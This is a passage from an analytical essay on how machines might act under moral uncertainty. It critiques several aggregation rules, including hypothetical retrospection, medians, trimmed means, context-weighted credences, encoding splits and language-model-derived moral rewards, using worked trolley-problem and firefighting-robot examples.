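*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) compares the objections to each policy instead of adding up scores. It builds on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, in which one judges a decision by imagining looking back on it from each of its possible outcomes, given what the agent knew when it decided.

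The algorithm checks every possible outcome of every policy. In a given outcome, a policy is open to objection under a moral theory if another policy could have turned out better by that theory and the agent should have expected that other policy to be better. For each theory, the algorithm calculates the probability of an outcome in which the policy is open to objection. The sum of these probabilities across theories is the policy's "non-acceptability", and the algorithm picks the policy with the lowest sum.

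In the main example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. In a simple version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, or 84% in total. If he steals at once, both have a 60% chance of surviving together, and otherwise one or both die. If each death scores −10, the expected score under utilitarianism is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing. Another theory absolutely forbids theft.

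| Policy | Utilitarian objection | Objection to theft | Non-acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Steal at once | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait an hour, then steal | 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.16 |

By this calculation Hal should wait. Scoring a death at −10 or −10,000 gives the same result, because only the comparison between policies matters. This solves the problem of choosing a unit, but the method also ignores stakes, because each theory can add at most 1 to a policy's total. If a thousand patients depended on the insulin instead of Hal alone, the table would be the same and the algorithm would still select the policy under which they die.

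The method also does badly with compromises. In the double grid, where outcomes are certain, deontology objects to pushing and utilitarianism objects to doing nothing, so each of these has a total of 1. Both theories object to switching, since each has an option it prefers, so the compromise comes last with a total of 2. (The formula that Kolker and colleagues give counts every objection from every alternative policy separately. On that count each option has a total of 2, and they tie as they do under the Borda rule.)

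Kolker and colleagues replace credences with a ranking of theories that allows ties. A theory's objection to a policy fails if a higher-ranked theory favours that policy. In a longer version of the example, they treat concern for Hal and concern for Carla as separate theories. Hal steals if the two rank equally or if concern for Hal ranks higher, and he stays at home if concern for Carla ranks higher. When they add the ban on theft at equal rank, he still steals, although non-acceptability rises from 0.109 to 0.237.

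Since theories of equal rank count equally, the result depends on how the designer divides them up. With two identical copies of deontology, the totals in the double grid would be 2 for pushing, 3 for switching and 1 for doing nothing, so the machine would do nothing.

### Medians and trimmed means

Under MEC, a deontology with 1% credence determined the firefighting robot's action because its scores were so large. Szabo and colleagues propose two rules that prevent this. For each option, the *highest median* rule takes the score with at most half of the credence on scores above it and at most half on scores below it. The *trimmed mean* discards the lowest and highest scores, up to a share k of the credence at each end, and averages the rest.

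The trimmed mean (with k set to 10%) and the median both ignore the deontological scores and send the robot to the left-hand room, whether the score for that room is −10,000 or −110. Szabo and colleagues prove more generally that theories whose total credence is k or less can't systematically dominate the others under a trimmed mean, and that no group of theories with less than half of the credence can do so under the median.

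But when there are only two theories, the median follows the one with more credence. In the double grid, it chooses the compromise only when the credences are exactly equal, because it then averages the two theories' scores and matches MEC. Szabo and colleagues accept that a theory with more than half of the credence overrides all the others, however much is at stake, and suggest moderate trimming instead. The designer then has to choose the amount to trim, k. If k were 0.5%, the rule would keep the robot's deontological scores and send it right.

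Both rules also introduce a dependence on the zero point, which MEC and variance voting don't have. Suppose that in the classic grid with five people on the main track, three theories have equal credence:

| | Switch | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Third theory | 0 | −0.5 |
| *Median* | −1 | −0.5 |

The median rule selects doing nothing, although two of the three theories prefer switching. If the designer decides that the third theory should also count two units of harm that will happen whatever the machine does, that theory's scores become −2 for switching and −2.5 for doing nothing. The medians become −1 and −2.5, and the machine switches. Under MEC, this change would not affect the choice, because it lowers both options' scores equally. The median rule's sensitivity to it is consistent with Szabo and colleagues' assumption that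 all theories share a scale with a common zero. But a designer who doubts that utilitarianism and deontology share a unit has even more reason to doubt that they share a zero.

The trimmed mean has a worse problem, which Szabo and colleagues don't mention. It can choose an option that every theory considers inferior. In this example, k is 10%:

| Theory | Credence | Option A | Option B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
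| 1 | 0.1 | −40 | −100 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −49 | −50 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| *Trimmed mean* | | −13.1 | −11.1 |

All three theories prefer A, but the trimmed mean chooses B. It discards B's lowest score, −100, because that score comes from a theory with only 10% of the credence. A's lowest score comes from Theory 2, which has too much credence to discard, so all of A's bad scores still count. Respect for unanimity was one of the few limits on what a designer could bring about by re-encoding theories, and the trimmed mean removes that limit.

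### Credences that depend on the context

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil adjust the credences instead of the scores. They argue that people state their confidence in moral theories in response to simplified cases, while a machine acts in situations where some theories are harder to apply. In their example, the firefighting robot is now in a hospital in a country under blockade. One room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics, and the other contains an unconscious patient. The value of saving the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot doesn't have the time or computing power to predict well.

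Szabo and Modgil therefore give each combination of action and theory a factor between 0 and 1, which can lower the theory's credence for that action. Utilitarianism's factor for the left-hand room is 0.1, while its credence for the right-hand room stays the same. Factors can also lower the credence of rule-based theories in situations the rules didn't foresee, such as when an ambulance has to drive into a park that bans vehicles.

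They show that a wide class of aggregation rules, including MEC, can then violate unanimity. For example, suppose that 50 people are in danger, and that attending to the left-hand room would save 30 while attending to the right-hand room would save 20. Deontology also ranks the left-hand room slightly higher, with scores of 1 and 0. Each theory starts with a credence of 0.5. For the left-hand room, the factor of 0.1 reduces utilitarianism's credence to 0.05, or 0.09 if the designer rescales the two credences to sum to 1.

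| Utilitarian score | Left, adjusted sum | Right, adjusted sum | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved (30 and 20) | 3.6 | 10 | Right |
| Lives lost (−20 and −30) | −0.9 | −15 | Left |

In the first row, the robot goes right although both theories favour left. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. They think the result reveals a limitation of methods that ignore context, not a mistake in their own method.

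The second row makes this hard to accept. Counting lives lost instead of lives saved subtracts 50 from both utilitarian scores, which makes no difference to a utilitarian but reverses the robot's choice. Lowering a theory's credence for one option makes that option worse if the theory's score is positive and better if it is negative. As with medians and trimmed means, the designer has to justify the choice of zero point.

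Putting the doubt about the blockade into the scores would be safer. If the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the blockade will end soon and make the insulin unnecessary, it should multiply the lives saved in the left-hand room by 0.3 when it calculates the utilitarian score. The theories' credences then stay the same for both rooms, and no unanimous preference is overruled. This doesn't help when the robot can't estimate the chance, the case that worries Szabo and Modgil most, but in that case their factor of 0.1 is also a guess.

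### Giving each encoding its own credence

A designer can also divide a theory's credence among several plausible encodings, as in some of the earlier examples. This is appealing because methods for handling moral uncertainty already deal with doubt, and doubt about the penalty for pushing seems to be doubt of the same kind. Dividing the credence also exposes the designer's assumptions to criticism.

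The designer then has to assign a credence to each encoding. Treating all possibilities as equally likely gives different results depending on how the designer describes them. Suppose the designer knows only that pushing is between 1 and 10 times as bad as switching. With five people on the main track and equal credences in the two theories, switching wins under variance voting only if this ratio is above 4/3. If all ratios between 1 and 10 are equally likely, the chance that the ratio is too low is about 4%. But the designer could describe the same encodings by the probability of pushing that would be as bad as switching for certain, which ranges from 10% to 100%. If all those probabilities are equally likely, the chance that the ratio is too low is about 28%.

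Under MEC, dividing the credence may also fail to limit the effect of an extreme encoding. Suppose that, in the classic grid, 99% of deontology's credence goes to an encoding that sets the penalty for switching at 1, and the remaining 1% goes to one that sets it at 1,000. The average penalty is about 11. With five people on the main track, the credence in utilitarianism needed for switching rises from 0.20 to 0.73, almost entirely because of an encoding that the designer considers very unlikely.

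Variance voting limits this effect, but the designer has to decide whether to normalize the encodings before or after merging them. Suppose deontology and utilitarianism have equal credence, and deontology's credence is split between the two rows used earlier for the double grid, with 20% on (−4, −1, 0) and 80% on (−1.1, −1, 0). The machine pushes if the designer normalizes each row separately, but switches if the designer first averages the rows, which gives (−1.68, −1, 0), and then normalizes the result. Averaging first makes sense only if a penalty of 1 means the same thing in both rows.

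Some voting systems also give a theory more influence when a designer divides it. In Ecoffet and Lehman's vote-buying example, splitting deontology in two turned a 55% win for switching into a 54% win for doing nothing. Scaling the votes, rather than the budgets, by credence prevents this.

Scaling the votes removes the reward for splitting a theory, but Ecoffet and Lehman claim this protection only when the new versions have the same preferences as the original. A designer who divides a theory into different encodings usually does so because the encodings have different preferences, and scaling can't determine how much credence each version deserves.

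### Scores from people and language models

A designer could collect the scores instead of choosing them. One way is to infer a common scale from people's judgments about what a machine should do under moral uncertainty, as in the earlier example of the penalty for switching. Ecoffet and Lehman cite Riedener's *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020) for this idea.

The method can be used to choose between scores of −1 and −10 for switching, although Ecoffet and Lehman saw no fact of the matter about which is correct. But the resulting score reflects how the respondents would trade the theories off, not how bad deontologists think switching is, so it depends on who is asked. It also depends on the rule used to infer it. With two options and equal credences, the narrow version of variance voting gives a tie however many people are on the track, so no penalty could reproduce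 the judgment that the machine should switch only above a certain number of people.

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, get the numbers from a language model. Their system, AMULED, uses a moral reward to further train an agent that has already learned a task. They prompt the language model to assess the available actions from five perspectives: consequentialist, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. For each perspective, the model assigns each action a degree of belief that it is the right one. An algorithm combines these values into a probability for each action, which serves as the reward.

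The researchers borrow the combination method from engineering, where it merges readings from several sensors. It measures how far two sets of beliefs m₁ and m₂ disagree with

H((m₁ + m₂)/2) − ½H(m₁) − ½H(m₂)

where H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out the beliefs are. Sources that disagree with the rest get less credibility. Suppose two perspectives put beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on pushing, switching and doing nothing, and a third puts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on them. The disagreement is 0 between the first two and 0.37 bits between either of them and the third. The third perspective is therefore twice as far from the others on average, and it loses influence for that reason as well as being outnumbered.

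Treating an outlier as a likely error makes sense for sensors, because they all measure the same quantity. Moral theories, however, may disagree because they value different things. If four perspectives condemn an action that deontology alone permits, that is no evidence that the model has misread deontology. Dubey and colleagues also choose which perspectives to include, and merging care ethics with virtue ethics, or splitting consequentialism in two, would change which perspective counts as the outlier.

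Degrees of belief are a questionable substitute for choiceworthiness. A consequentialist can be certain that saving five people is better than saving four, and equally certain that saving five is better than saving nobody. The degree of belief is 1 in both cases, although far more is at stake in the second. A reward built from such beliefs reflects confidence, and reflects stakes only if the model happens to mix the two.

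Dubey and colleagues present AMULED as a way to rely less on handcrafted ethical rewards, and it spares the designer from writing a penalty for every situation. The designer instead shapes the encoding by describing the five perspectives, wording the prompts and choosing the model. Dubey and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini and compare it with three other models. Replacing the model with a newer one may change how all five perspectives are encoded, even if the designer edits no scores.
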